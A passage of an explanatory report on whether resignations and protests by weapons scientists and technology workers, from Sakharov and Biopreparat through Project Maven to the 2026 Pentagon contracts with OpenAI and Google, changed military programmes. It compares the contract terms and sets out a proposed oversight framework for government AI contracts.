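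The next year Sakharov circulated an essay, *Reflections*, that criticised Soviet society and set out ideas for the world's future. The head of the KGB, the Soviet security service, sent Yuli Khariton, a senior weapons scientist, to persuade him to withdraw it. Sakharov told him it was too late and that the essay expressed his beliefs. A dissident gave a copy to a Dutch journalist, and the New York Times printed it in July 1968. Publishers estimated that more than 18 million copies appeared worldwide within two years. The government barred Sakharov from secret work and punished many people who had circulated the essay. In January 1980 police detained him and the state sent him into internal exile, according to the Chronicle of Current Events' *Sakharov in exile, January-April 1980* (1980).

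Sakharov went from addressing a few powerful officials to addressing a very large audience with no official power. Sakharov (1981) wrote that his ideas had "foreshadowed important new directions in world and Soviet politics". This was his own judgement, and foreshadowing a change is not the same as causing it. Nothing in these accounts suggests that weapons work slowed after he lost his clearance.

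### Biopreparat and the Sverdlovsk leak

The Soviet Union signed the 1972 treaty banning biological weapons while greatly expanding its own programme, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program* (2012). Much of the work took place at Biopreparat, a network of institutes with a civilian cover. Because the programme did not officially exist, staff who worried about an accident could hardly warn the public or an outside inspector.

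In April 1979 anthrax escaped from Compound 19, a military plant in Sverdlovsk. Someone had removed a clogged filter from an exhaust vent and nobody replaced it, so the machines blew spores over the neighbourhood for several hours. *High-risk human-caused pathogen exposure events from 1975-2016* attributes the leak to a miscommunication about a filter removed for cleaning. Other plants can avoid ordinary handover mistakes like this one if they hear about them.

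The Soviet government instead blamed contaminated meat, so it could not openly warn anyone about filters. Officially, 96 people fell ill and 66 died, but *Epidemiological indicators of accidental laboratory-origin outbreaks* notes that witnesses put the deaths at about 105 and that the KGB reportedly destroyed most of the hospital records.

Some information got out anyway, slowly and with errors. According to Meselson's *The Biological Weapons Convention and the Sverdlovsk Anthrax Outbreak of 1979*, the first published report to give the correct place and time came from an anonymous source in a Russian émigré magazine in January 1980. The report attributed the outbreak to an explosion. Documents at the National Security Archive, a research institute, show that American intelligence analysts went back through satellite images and found roadblocks and decontamination trucks around Compound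 19. This evidence was consistent with an accident but didn't prove one, and the American and Soviet governments argued about it for a decade.

Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a Biopreparat institute, fled to Britain in October 1989. He described work on genetically engineered pathogens and a programme ten times larger than British or American intelligence had estimated, according to the Federation of American Scientists. Governments mostly kept the matter between themselves for several years. President George H. W. Bush did not raise it with Mikhail Gorbachev at their summit in December 1989. Internal documents described in History News Network's *Cracking open the Soviet biological weapons system, 1990* (2010) show Soviet leaders debating how to maintain the cover-up and rebuffing Western protests. Moscow admitted the programme only after Boris Yeltsin became Russia's president, according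 to The Times' *Vladimir Pasechnik* (2001). The Spectator (1993) was the first British publication to name Pasechnik, in January 1993.

Ken Alibek, Biopreparat's deputy director, resigned and fled to the United States in 1992. In *Biohazard*, he writes that he gave American officials their first comprehensive picture of the Soviet biological weapons programme. He also helped to explain the Sverdlovsk leak, but his account was second-hand because Compound 19, where the leak occurred, belonged to the army rather than Biopreparat.

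The best evidence about Sverdlovsk came from people who had never fled. In 1992 a team led by the Harvard biologist Matthew Meselson interviewed victims' families and worked with two local pathologists who had done autopsies in 1979 and could re-examine preserved tissue. Meselson, Guillemin and colleagues (1994) found in *The Sverdlovsk Anthrax Outbreak of 1979* that most victims had lived or worked in a narrow strip running from the military plant to the southern edge of the city. Livestock had died farther along the same line. That pattern fits spores drifting on the wind and is very hard to explain by bad meat. Establishing this publicly took 15 years, though someone at the plant must have known the cause within days.

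Speaking out was still risky for scientists when Russia first became politically freer. After the chemist Vil Mirzayanov revealed a Russian chemical weapons programme in the early 1990s, the prime minister signed a secret decree that retroactively made the disclosure a crime, according to *Post-Soviet Sakharovs* (2016).

### Did departures lead to arms control?

None of these people stopped a programme by leaving it. The case that they later helped arms control rests mostly on Pugwash, and especially on the 1972 treaty limiting anti-ballistic missiles. American scientists had concluded that missile defences were dangerous because the other side would build more warheads to overwhelm them. They also thought defences would give an advantage in a crisis to whichever side struck first, since its defences would then face only a weakened reply. They made this argument at Pugwash and in private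 meetings to Soviet colleagues, some of whom had access to the Soviet leadership. At least one leading Soviet scientist seems to have changed his mind. The political scientist Matthew Evangelista credits Pugwash with an important part in preparing the treaty.

But Soviet leaders also heard the argument from American officials, wanted an agreement with Washington, and may already have doubted that their own defences would work. *The Pugwash Conferences and the Global Cold War* (Kraft, Nehring and Sachse, 2018) concludes that Pugwash arguably influenced the climate of opinion and may have influenced policy directly, but notes that many of the relevant documents are still classified. It seems plausible that Pugwash influenced one treaty, but nobody can yet separate its influence from the other causes.

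Rotblat's departure from Los Alamos may not have mattered, even if Pugwash did. Szilard and Rabinowitch stayed on the Manhattan Project until the bomb was finished and still became prominent campaigners. Rotblat's early exit gave him moral authority, but the public did not know the full story until 1985, long after the treaties of the 1960s and 1970s. In the Soviet Union, Pugwash depended on scientists the government still trusted. Sakharov's experience suggests that scientists who broke with the state could quickly lose that trust.

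Public pressure, rather than protest by scientists, may explain the arms control treaties of 1963 and 1972. In *The Role of Scientists in Reducing Nuclear Threats*, von Hippel (2025) argues that politicians are more likely to listen to scientists when the public is engaged. His examples include the 1963 treaty, which banned most nuclear tests, and the 1972 treaty, which limited missile defences. In *From the Partial Test Ban Treaty to a Nuclear Weapons-Free World*, the historian Lawrence Wittner credits the 1963 treaty to the mass campaign for disarmament. The MIT protesters of 1969 also belonged to a mass movement, and they opposed the defences that the 1972 treaty limited. Fifty years after the protest, one of them wrote in Inside Higher Ed and was no longer as confident that the day of protest had lasting significance.

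Pasechnik and Alibek are stronger examples of the value of leaving, because they had information that Western governments could not easily get any other way. They exposed how badly the Soviet Union was violating the treaty, which was already 17 years old when Pasechnik fled. It is less clear how far they helped to end the programme, because the Soviet Union collapsed two years after Pasechnik's escape and Biopreparat then lost more than half of its scientific staff.

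Famous cases also make leaving look more effective than it was. Rotblat is well known because he won a Nobel Prize. Scientists who left quietly and achieved nothing are much less likely to appear in the histories.

### Limits of the comparison with AI labs

Staff at a private AI lab can usually resign without breaking the law. Some people in these weapons programmes could not, including at least two signatories of Szilard's petition, who were soldiers. When leaving is easy, a departure is harder to interpret. A researcher who leaves one lab for a well-paid job at another may be protesting or may simply want the job, whereas Pasechnik's escape was clearly not an ordinary career move.

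The Manhattan Project's scientists also had less bargaining power than AI researchers, because the country was at war and Groves had no competitor for his staff. Scientists who left still took knowledge with them. Chadwick wanted Rotblat back in Liverpool partly because Rotblat knew so much about the equipment at Los Alamos. But Chadwick valued his technical skill, and there was no rival American bomb project where Rotblat could have introduced a more cautious way of working.

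AI labs resemble earlier weapons programmes more closely when their work is classified. A cleared engineer who finds a fault in a military system may be unable to tell colleagues in the same building, let alone the press. If she resigns, she may have to keep her reason secret, as Rotblat did.

Most of these scientists were objecting to how a government might use a weapon that worked as intended. Sverdlovsk was the only accident, so it is the closest parallel to safety in the narrow sense of preventing accidents. The plant's staff needed a reliable way to tell the next shift that a filter was missing, which resignations or petitions would not have given them.

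## Which worker protests changed military technology contracts from 2018 to 2025?

Staff at large technology companies who took their objections to reporters risked their jobs but, unlike most weapons scientists, not their freedom. Six staff protests drew wide attention between 2018 and 2025. Google gave up a Pentagon contract after one, and Microsoft cut some services to an Israeli military unit after another. The work continued in both cases because other companies were willing to do it.

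### Project Maven

The Pentagon began Project Maven in April 2017 to label objects in drone footage automatically, because its drones recorded far more video than analysts could watch. Google joined that September as a subcontractor. The contract was worth $9 million, but executives thought it could grow to $250 million a year and lead to other defence work, according to The Intercept (2019).

Many Google employees first heard of the contract in late February 2018, and The Intercept and Gizmodo made it public in March. Nearly 4,000 employees signed a petition asking Google to cancel the contract immediately and adopt a policy against future military work. By May, about a dozen had resigned in protest. Gizmodo (2018) called these the first known mass resignations at Google over a business decision. Some of those leaving thought that humans, not algorithms, should do work that might lead to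 killing. Others complained that executives had become less open with staff and less interested in their objections. One said they had begun to wonder why they were still at Google when they could no longer recommend it to anyone in good faith.

Google's managers defended the contract at first. Diane Greene, who ran Google's cloud business, called the work "non-offensive", and the company said its software only flagged images for people to review. Greene also hosted debates with speakers for and against the project. Google argued that it was supplying open-source software, which the Pentagon could keep using without the company's help. In May, staff were still waiting for an ethics policy that managers had promised within weeks.

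The petitioners had asked for immediate cancellation and a ban on all military work. On 1 June Greene told staff that Google would instead let the contract expire in March 2019. Google also promised not to pursue similar Pentagon contracts, according to an email to the signatories described in Bloomberg's *Google petition threatens Pentagon cloud contracts* (2018).

The protest is the most likely cause of this decision, because Google's executives had wanted the contract and had spent three months defending it. Which part of the protest mattered most is less clear. Google could easily replace a dozen employees, but some of the doubters were much more senior. Jeff Dean, the head of AI, was willing to sell services such as Gmail to the military but had reservations about AI in autonomous weapons.

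### Google's AI principles and the JEDI bid

The promised policy appeared a few days later. Google listed seven objectives for its AI work, such as avoiding unfair bias and testing for safety, and four kinds of AI that it would not design or deploy:

- technologies likely to cause overall harm, unless the benefits substantially outweighed the risks
- weapons, and other technologies whose "principal purpose or implementation" is to injure people or directly facilitate injury
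- surveillance that violates "internationally accepted norms"
- technologies whose purpose contravenes widely accepted principles of international law and human rights

Google also said it would keep working with the military on cybersecurity, training, recruitment, veterans' healthcare, and search and rescue. The principles therefore fell well short of the ban the petitioners had requested. They also did not make clear whether Maven was prohibited. Software that labels vehicles in a video is not obviously a weapon, but it may directly facilitate injury if an analyst uses the labels to choose a target. The answer depended largely on who interpreted the wording, and the organisers warned in an email to signatories that staff must not be "cut out of the process".

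In October 2018 Google withdrew from the competition for JEDI, a Pentagon cloud contract worth up to $10 billion. Fox Business' *Google pulls out of race for billion dollar Pentagon defense contract* quotes the company's two reasons: it could not be sure that the work would fit its AI principles, and it lacked government certifications for parts of it. The second reason would probably have been enough. Google had provisional approval to handle government data at the "moderate" security level, while Amazon and Microsoft held higher clearances, according to Firstpost. Bloomberg had described Google as a long shot even before the protests. Android Central's *Google withdraws its bid for Pentagon's $10 billion cloud contract* reported Google's statement that it would have bid for parts of JEDI if the Pentagon had allowed more than one supplier. JEDI is therefore weak evidence of the protesters'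 influence, although the protests did hurt Google's chances, and in April a senior defence official had called the company's internal divisions "baggage".

### Who took over Maven

Google's departure was less complete than the announcement suggested. In March 2019 Kent Walker, a senior vice president, told staff that another technology company would take over the work and run some of it on Google's basic cloud computing service. Google's internal ethics reviewers had approved the arrangement. The Pentagon also kept using Google's algorithms after the protest. *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare* (Kraus, 2026), which draws on a history of the project by the journalist Katrina Manson, recounts that a different company maintained them until early 2020. The military stopped using the algorithms only when Apple bought that company and ended its Maven work.

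*When Google abandoned a Pentagon project in 2018* (Carnevale) reports that contracts found by the researcher Jack Poulson indicate that Microsoft and Amazon stepped in when Google left. Palantir, a data analysis company, gained the most in the long run. In 2018 it had begun working on a platform for displaying Maven's results, and this platform became the Maven Smart System, the military's main AI software for choosing targets. In May 2025 the Pentagon raised the value of one contract for the system from $480 million to nearly $1.3 billion, according to *Pentagon surges Palantir Maven Smart System contract spending to more than $1B* (Maher, 2025). American forces used the system to help strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war with Iran, according to CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*

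Some of Maven's supporters think the protest did harm. In August 2021 an American drone strike in Kabul killed ten civilians. Maven played no part in the strike, and a member of its team wrote on LinkedIn that the ten would have lived if the military had been able to deploy AI on drone footage without delay, which he blamed on Google's resistance. Better image analysis might well save civilians, but there is little sign of such a delay in Kraus's account. Maven expanded to more than 60 sites in 2018, the year of the protest, and the military used Google's algorithms throughout. Early versions were also wrong in more than half of their detections, so faster deployment could have caused mistakes as well as prevented them.

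### Protests at Microsoft and Amazon

Employees at other companies tried to repeat the Maven protest. In November 2018 the US Army gave Microsoft a $479 million contract to adapt HoloLens, a headset that overlays images on the wearer's view, for soldiers. In February 2019 more than 250 employees signed a letter to the chief executive, Satya Nadella. They asked Microsoft to cancel the contract, stop developing weapons and appoint an independent ethics board with enforcement powers, according to Auganix's *Microsoft employees call on company to end $479 million IVAS contract* (2019). Some had worked on HoloLens before the army was a customer, and they objected that nobody had properly told them how the army would use their work.

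Nadella refused within days. He told CNN that Microsoft would not withhold technology from institutions "that we have elected in democracies", according to Task & Purpose's *‘We do not want to become war profiteers’*. About two years later, the army ordered 120,000 headsets under a contract worth up to $21.9 billion. Microsoft eventually gave up the programme, and in April 2025 the army approved its transfer to Anduril, a defence company. But by then the programme's problems were delays, development difficulties and cost, according to Defense One's *With IVAS takeover, Anduril looks to build out human-machine ‘ecosystem’* (2025).

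At Amazon the main dispute was about the police. In a June 2018 letter, employees asked the chief executive, Jeff Bezos, to stop selling Rekognition, Amazon's facial recognition software, to law enforcement and to stop hosting Palantir on Amazon's cloud. By October more than 450 employees had signed the letter, and one of them wrote anonymously that management had not replied, according to Business Insider's *An Amazon staffer says over 450 employees wrote to Jeff Bezos* (2018).

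In June 2020, two years after the staff letter, Amazon announced a one-year pause on police use of Rekognition, which it later extended indefinitely. The announcement came during the protests over the police killing of George Floyd, and Michigan Public's *Amazon Halts Police Use Of Its Facial Recognition Technology* (2020) credits pressure from police-reform and civil rights groups, so the pause alone doesn't show that the letter succeeded. Employees may still have made the decision easier by raising the issue early. The pause also had limits. In January 2024 a government inventory revealed that the FBI was using the software, Computer Weekly reported.

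### Project Nimbus and Google DeepMind

Project Nimbus is a $1.2 billion contract, signed in 2021, under which Google and Amazon provide cloud services to the Israeli government. On 16 April 2024 Google employees occupied parts of the company's offices in New York and Sunnyvale, California, and demanded that it withdraw from the contract. The contract continued, and Google dismissed 28 people the next day and about 50 in all, by the organisers' count. Google said that the dismissed employees had disrupted colleagues' work and that Nimbus was not for highly sensitive, classified or military work related to weapons or intelligence.

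A month later nearly 200 staff at Google DeepMind, the company's main AI laboratory, signed a letter asking it to end its ties to military organisations and create a body to prevent future military use. DeepMind's founders had sought a commitment against military use when Google bought their company in 2014, so the signatories were also asking managers to honour an old promise. Google replied that it complied with its AI principles, and it did not end any contract. Nine months later it removed the parts of those principles most relevant to military use.

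### Microsoft and the Israeli military

Microsoft's staff had also been asking how the Israeli military used the company's products. In May 2025, Microsoft (2025) answered that its internal reviewers and an outside firm had interviewed dozens of employees and found no evidence that anyone had used its cloud or AI services to harm people in Gaza. The company acknowledged that it could not see what customers did with its software on their own servers.

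On 6 August 2025 The Guardian reported that an Israeli military unit was using Microsoft's cloud, Azure, to store recordings of Palestinians' phone calls obtained through mass surveillance. Microsoft hired a law firm to investigate, and members of the staff campaign No Azure for Apartheid held a sit-in in the office of Microsoft's president, Brad Smith. On 25 September Smith told employees in *Update on ongoing Microsoft review* (2025) that the company had found evidence for parts of the report and had disabled some of the unit's storage and AI services. He thanked The Guardian, whose sources included people outside Microsoft with information the company could not obtain because it had promised not to read its customers' data.

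The order of events suggests that the newspaper's evidence changed the decision. Employees had complained for months, and the company had investigated and cleared itself. It reached a different conclusion about seven weeks after outsiders supplied specific facts. Staff pressure may still explain why it acted so quickly.

The campaign had demanded that Microsoft end all ties with the Israeli military, but an organiser quoted by TechYes said that the vast majority of the contract remained. The unit reportedly moved its data to Amazon's cloud, according to The American Israelite's *Microsoft cuts off Israeli military unit over mass surveillance allegations*.

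Microsoft also changed its procedures. According to its *Summary of 2025 External Investigation and Follow Up*, released in June 2026, employees can now report concerns about the development or use of its technology through a dedicated channel, anonymously if they wish, and the company is revising how it reviews national security contracts before signing them. These changes could affect Microsoft's safety culture more than the loss of one unit's business, provided that someone with authority acts on the reports. Microsoft gave no figures on how often that happens.

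### Why some protests succeeded

| Protest | Main demand | Visible support | Contract value | Management's response | Two years later |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google, Project Maven (2018) | Cancel the contract and refuse military work | About 4,000 signatures, about 12 resignations | $9 million, with hopes of $250 million a year | Let the contract expire | Other companies were doing the work |
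| Amazon, facial recognition (2018) | End sales to police and stop hosting Palantir | Over 450 signatures | Not public | No reply by October 2018 | One-year pause on police use, mainly after outside pressure |
| Microsoft, HoloLens (2019) | Cancel the contract and stop developing weapons | Over 250 signatures | $479 million | Refused | Contract for up to $21.9 billion |
| Google, Project Nimbus (2024) | Withdraw from the contract | Sit-ins at two offices | $1.2 billion, shared with Amazon | Dismissed about 50 people | No withdrawal |
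| Google DeepMind (2024) | End military ties | Nearly 200 signatures | Several contracts | No contract ended | Pledge against weapons removed, classified Pentagon deal signed |
| Microsoft, Israeli military (2025) | End all ties | Sit-in and staff campaign | Not public | Cut some services to one unit | After nine months, other work continued |

Contract size fits this pattern fairly well. Google gave up $9 million and Microsoft gave up part of one customer's business, while protests against contracts worth hundreds of millions failed. But Google's executives had valued Maven for the business it might bring later, so they thought they were giving up much more than $9 million.

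A shortage of skilled workers helped the Maven protesters because they could credibly threaten to leave. But the shortage cannot fully explain the outcome, since Microsoft and Amazon were hiring in much the same market when they ignored staff protests in 2018 and 2019. Microsoft made its concession in 2025, when layoffs had weakened employees' bargaining position across the industry. Google's protest also drew roughly 4,000 signatures, compared with a few hundred at each of the other companies.

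None of these companies faced a known government penalty for refusing the work, so penalties cannot explain why some protests succeeded and others failed.

Reporters covered all six protests, so press coverage alone did not decide the outcome either. But most Google employees had not known about the Maven contract until reporters revealed it, and most Microsoft employees had not known how the Israeli unit was using Azure. The army, by contrast, had announced the HoloLens contract itself. Microsoft's managers also had an easier decision in 2025 than in 2019, because the company's terms of service already banned mass surveillance of civilians. They could enforce that rule without accepting the protesters' wider view of military work.

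Six cases are too few to separate these explanations, and they are not a random sample. For example, staff might object to 100 contracts and managers might back down over 10 of them. If reporters covered eight of the concessions but only 16 of the 90 failures, a third of the known protests would have succeeded, although the true rate was one in ten. Known cases can also understate staff influence, since a manager who quietly drops a bid because engineers dislike it has no reason to tell anyone. Such decisions may be the most common way that staff influence military work.

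### How Google changed after Maven

Google later made another protest on that scale harder to organise. In *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts* (Nolan, 2026), Laura Nolan, who resigned over Maven and is not the article's author, said that the company closed many internal mailing lists and its internal social network, which she believes it learned to do from Maven. Google may have had other reasons, but the effect on employees' ability to speak up would be similar. Closing the forums made it harder for everyone who stayed to find out how many colleagues agreed with them, while the departure of a dozen people could hardly change the general opinion of a workforce that size.

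Nolan also blamed layoffs and cost-cutting for employees' loss of influence. She said companies had usually treated technology workers well, so the workers had never organised effectively.

On 4 February 2025 Google removed its list of AI applications it would not pursue, which included weapons and surveillance that violates international norms. Google's *Responsible AI* gave two main reasons: AI had become a general-purpose technology used by billions of people, and democracies needed to lead in a global competition, with companies and governments working together to support national security. Google kept a commitment to stay consistent with widely accepted principles of international law and human rights, and said it would assess whether each project's benefits substantially outweighed its risks. Managers would now judge projects case by case instead of applying a specific prohibition that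 employees could check a contract against.

Parul Koul, president of the Alphabet Workers Union, which represents some Google employees, said after the revision that there was still "long-standing employee sentiment" against being in the business of war, according to AlterNet. The pledge had lasted less than seven years, and Google was no longer publicly committed to it when it negotiated its classified agreement with the Pentagon in 2026.

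## What did protests and resignations achieve in the Pentagon disputes of 2026?

Early in 2026 the Pentagon pressed AI labs to accept any lawful use of their models on classified networks, and hundreds of employees at OpenAI and Google objected. Their objections helped win tighter wording in OpenAI's contract, but neither company gave up its deal. Anthropic refused the Pentagon's terms, though there is little public evidence that its staff were the deciding factor.

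### OpenAI's contract and its amendments

OpenAI had publicly supported Anthropic's red lines, but it reached its own classified agreement with the Pentagon on 27 February, hours after Anthropic's talks collapsed. It explained why the next day in *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026). It thought the American military needed strong models because potential adversaries were adopting them, and it wanted to calm the dispute between the Pentagon and the labs. It had also asked the Pentagon to offer every lab the same terms and told the government that it opposed designating Anthropic a supply-chain risk.

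OpenAI listed three red lines of its own: its models could not be used for mass domestic surveillance, for directing autonomous weapons, or for high-stakes automated decisions such as "social credit" scores. It said it would enforce them by running its models only in the cloud, keeping control of its safety stack (the filters and monitoring software around a model) and involving employees with security clearances.

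The contract excerpts in the same post were looser than the red lines. They let the Pentagon use the models for "all lawful purposes" and, on surveillance, ruled out only "unconstrained monitoring" of Americans' private information, as defined by existing law. The original clause did not clearly forbid agencies from buying personal data from brokers and feeding it to AI systems, a practice that legal experts told Nolan is lawful and could in effect amount to mass surveillance.

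The Decoder reported that OpenAI employees publicly questioned the deal and that some ChatGPT users cancelled their accounts and switched to Claude, which rose to first place in Apple's App Store. Noam Brown, an OpenAI researcher, acknowledged that the original wording had left "legitimate questions unanswered" about new ways AI could enable legal surveillance, according to TechRadar. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, apologised for the deal, which he called "sloppy and opportunistic".

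Altman went back to the Pentagon, and on 2 March OpenAI published two new clauses. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported the next day that the two sides had agreed on the changes but had not yet formally signed them. Under the first clause, the system "shall not be intentionally used" for domestic surveillance of Americans. Under the second, this ban covers deliberate tracking or monitoring, including with personal data the government has bought. OpenAI also said the Pentagon's intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency, could not use its services without a new agreement.

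The reference to purchased data improved on the original by addressing its main gap. But the words "intentionally" and "deliberate" leave room for argument. Suppose an analyst uses a model to search a large set of purchased phone records for foreign agents, and it also flags 500 Americans. The Pentagon could say that it never meant to monitor them, while OpenAI could say that anyone running such a search knows it will pick up some Americans. The published wording also gives non-Americans outside the United States no comparable protection.

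It is hard to say how much credit the staff deserve. Employees and customers complained during the same few days, and outside critics were also finding fault with the contract. Customers probably gave OpenAI the stronger reason to hurry, since it depends on the public far more than a traditional defence contractor does. Employees may have had more influence on what changed, because the new clauses address the problem Brown described. But Brown did not think better wording was enough, and said that people's safety should not depend on trusting AI companies or spy agencies.

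Outsiders still cannot check the whole agreement. In March, The Intercept (2026) argued that OpenAI's shifting explanations had only raised more doubts. In September, it published a document, signed by both sides, indicating that OpenAI had agreed to an expanded version of its 2025 Pentagon contract on 6 February, three weeks before the public dispute came to a head. Employees who objected to the classified agreement were therefore arguing mostly about the excerpts OpenAI had chosen to publish.

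### Two departures from OpenAI

Caitlin Kalinowski, who had run OpenAI's hardware and robotics work since November 2024, resigned over the agreement. She said that domestic surveillance without judicial oversight and lethal autonomy without human authorisation "are lines that deserved more deliberation than they got" (Nolan, 2026, *Google and OpenAI employees back Anthropic in a legal fight*).

The March amendments do not fully meet either objection, because they do not require a judge to approve anything and do not change the weapons clause. OpenAI's post lists no changes after 2 March, so Kalinowski's resignation does not seem to have led to further concessions. Part of her complaint was about process, though, and a company can respond to that by consulting staff earlier next time. Outsiders would be unlikely to see that change.

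Max Schwarzer also left OpenAI in 2026, for Anthropic, but the timing alone does not show that he left because of the contract. Researchers change labs for pay, colleagues or a more interesting project, and they often decide well before they announce it.

### The campaign inside Google

Google was still negotiating with the Pentagon when Anthropic refused. On 26 February Alex Turner, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, urged colleagues on an internal channel to support Anthropic. He also wrote a petition, which about 250 DeepMind and research staff signed within a day or two. They asked Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, to do everything in his power to stop any deal that crossed the same red lines, The New York Times reported. Nearly 900 employees of Google and OpenAI signed a separate open letter asking their companies to refuse government requests for domestic mass surveillance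 or autonomous lethal targeting.

Turner deliberately addressed the petition only to Dean, who helps lead the development of Google's Gemini models. He doubted that Google would care if 100 research engineers quit, but thought that losing Dean would be a disaster for the company. This is Belfield's bargaining argument applied to a real dispute. Dean and DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, had also signed a 2018 pledge not to take part in or support the development or use of lethal autonomous weapons. Turner thought the pledge obliged both men to leave if Google accepted the Pentagon's terms.

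On 9 March Dean and more than 30 other employees of OpenAI and Google filed an amicus brief, a submission from people outside a case, supporting Anthropic's lawsuits. Signing in a personal capacity, they warned that punishing a leading American AI company would damage the country's scientific and industrial competitiveness. Turner says he recruited eight of the 18 DeepMind signatories, including Dean. Google itself did not file a brief, although Turner had urged its lawyers to do so.

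In late April close to 600 employees signed a letter asking Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, to refuse classified AI work. Google signed the contract anyway, allowing the Pentagon to use its models for "any lawful government purpose". The letter later reached about 1,000 signatures, a DeepMind researcher told Nolan, compared with nearly 4,000 for the Maven petition in 2018. The researcher said many colleagues had not heard of the deal because Google had never clearly told them, and some did not know about the letter either. Turner learned of the contract from a group chat at 11:45 p.m.

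Google gave its reasons in general terms in a memo to staff on responsible AI and military partnerships, which did not explicitly mention the agreement. It said that it "proudly" worked with the US military and that providing access to its commercial models, on standard industry terms, was a responsible way to support national security. Hassabis had made the broader case after Google dropped its pledge against weapons in 2025, saying that the world had become more dangerous and that nobody could assume democratic values would win.

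Google's revised principles still require it to weigh each project's benefits against its risks, but Turner replied that Google cannot do this without knowing how the military will use Gemini. This is a strong objection to case-by-case judgement under an open-ended contract. It would be weaker if the Pentagon told Google about its main uses of Gemini, but the public does not know whether the Pentagon does so.

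Turner left DeepMind on 9 June without another job. He knew of one other person who had resigned over the deal, a director of Android security. In October Sofia Liguori, a research engineer who had joined DeepMind in 2023 to work on electricity grids, resigned over Google's military contracts with the United States and Israel. Biddle (2026) reports in *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract* that she had first stopped work for a time in April, using sick leave and holiday. She urged colleagues in a letter to "stay human". None of these departures led to an announced change in the contract.

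### Turner's account of his colleagues

Turner's *I tried to stop Google DeepMind's Pentagon deal. Then I quit* is the most detailed public account of the dispute, but he was the main campaigner and now criticizes people who did not follow his advice. He writes that senior managers assured him Google would never accept an "all lawful use" deal, and that Hassabis passed his alternative proposal to senior policy staff, who never sent him their assessment. Those managers may remember things differently, and Turner acknowledges there could have been a legitimate complication he did not know about.

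Turner criticizes Dean most harshly. He had lunch with Dean on 17 March but keeps most of the conversation private. He infers that Dean never threatened to resign, because he would expect such a threat to have produced at least some binding limits in the contract. This is possible but far from certain, since Dean could have threatened to leave and failed, or Pichai could have judged that angering the government would be worse than losing him. Turner's theory that one irreplaceable person could have stopped the deal therefore remains untested.

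Turner also looked for support outside the company. He says that Stuart Russell, an AI researcher and prominent opponent of autonomous weapons, agreed at a conference in February to seek a statement defending AI companies against government coercion. Neither the statement nor a promised poll of his association's members followed. According to Turner, the association's reasons included a lack of time and Anthropic having already announced its refusal.

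### Turner's 25-page proposal

Turner used his holidays to write contract terms that Google could offer the Pentagon instead. He later published a version that any AI company could adopt, *A red line and oversight Framework for government AI contracts*. It has two standards for what governments may do with a model and a system for checking whether contracts meet them.

The first standard requires appropriate human control over each decision to use force. A named person must form an independent judgement about the target, the risk to civilians and the law of war. Suppose a model recommends 300 targets an hour to a single officer, who has 12 seconds for each. Even if the officer approves every strike, the system would probably fail the standard because nobody could properly assess targets that quickly.

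This standard also applies when the model is only part of a targeting system, and it covers weapons meant to injure as well as those meant to kill. It exempts automatic defences against incoming missiles, along with logistics, planning and research without live targets. The company would ask to see the government's legal analysis and judge each use separately, but would not dictate military procedures.

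The second standard forbids using bulk data to profile people whom investigators have not already individually identified. An agency could not buy phone location data and have a model score everyone who attended a demonstration. It could ask the model to analyse a named suspect's records, but it would first need a judge's approval if the suspect were American or in the United States. The rules are looser abroad, where the military could use the model to identify unknown people in a war zone. Everywhere, investigators would need evidence that did not come from the model before subjecting anyone to sustained analysis.

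Turner would also restrict where models may run, so that the company could detect violations. Any use related to targeting or profiling would have to run in a cloud that the company can monitor and suspend. Isolated military networks could have only narrow models, for tasks such as translation or maintenance, under licences that expire after 12 months. If a government insisted on "all lawful use", the company would demand the legal memos behind each intended use and refuse any use that failed its standards.

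A review body of seven senior staff would apply these rules. At least four would come from AI research, two from teams that work with the public sector and one from another field, such as the law of war. The chief scientist would appoint them. They would normally have ten working days to review a sensitive contract before the company signed it, and could get up to ten more.

The review body could not block a contract. If it found that a contract broke a standard, only the chief scientist or the chief executive could let the deal go ahead, and would have to explain why in writing. The reviewers could then maintain their objection by majority vote. They could send it to the company's board with the support of six members, or five if the contract concerned the use of force. Their only direct power would be over monitoring, because the company would need their consent to weaken the tools that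 detect violations.

A yearly report would show AI staff how often managers had overridden the reviewers, at what level, and whether the reviewers still disagreed. If the review body found five of 40 contracts in breach and the chief executive went ahead with two of them, employees would learn that there had been two overrides, but not the details. An employee assigned to one of those projects could ask about its status and, if it had been overridden, could refuse to keep working on it and still keep their job. Managers could abolish the review body only after giving staff 30 days' notice and disclosing its unresolved findings.

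The design addresses a weakness of Google's 2018 principles, which the company could reinterpret or withdraw without telling staff how it had applied them. It would also give staff evidence for an objection or a resignation. But it depends heavily on the chief scientist, and Turner says Dean did not take up his suggestion that Dean lead the review body. Staff might also pay less attention to the number of overrides after a few years, especially if nobody explained the overrides.

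The bigger obstacle was the Pentagon, which was already punishing Anthropic for much narrower limits. A right to suspend the service during a military operation is very close to the veto officials had said they would never accept. Turner concedes that the Pentagon would have rejected his terms, and says Google could then have walked away. Adopting the proposal would probably have meant giving up the contract.

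### How the OpenAI and Google contracts compare

Google's reported terms are weaker than OpenAI's on all the main points in dispute:

| Subject | OpenAI, with the March amendments | Google, as reported |
|---|---|---|
| Surveillance of Americans | No intentional domestic surveillance, including with purchased personal data | The model "should not be used for" domestic mass surveillance without appropriate human oversight and control |
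| Autonomous weapons | The model may not independently direct weapons where law or Pentagon policy requires human control | The model "should not be used for" autonomous weapons, including target selection, without appropriate human oversight and control |
| Safety filters | OpenAI says it keeps full control | Google must help to adjust them at the government's request |
| Company's power over use | OpenAI says it could end the contract after a violation | No right to control or veto lawful operational decisions |

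Google's contract says "should not" rather than "shall not", and experts told Nolan that this wording creates no enforceable obligation for the Pentagon. The wording is also ambiguous, because the phrase about human oversight could apply to surveillance as well as weapons. On that reading, the contract would not even discourage mass surveillance if an official supervised it.

OpenAI's weapons clause is binding but adds little to existing rules. It bars the model from directing weapons on its own, but only where law, regulation or Pentagon policy already requires human control. OpenAI says the contract refers to today's rules, so the Pentagon could not escape the limit by changing its policy. But in the published excerpt, the only Pentagon policy cited with a date appears in a sentence about testing, and the phrase about human control has no date. A future government could argue that this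 phrase refers to whatever policy is in force at the time.

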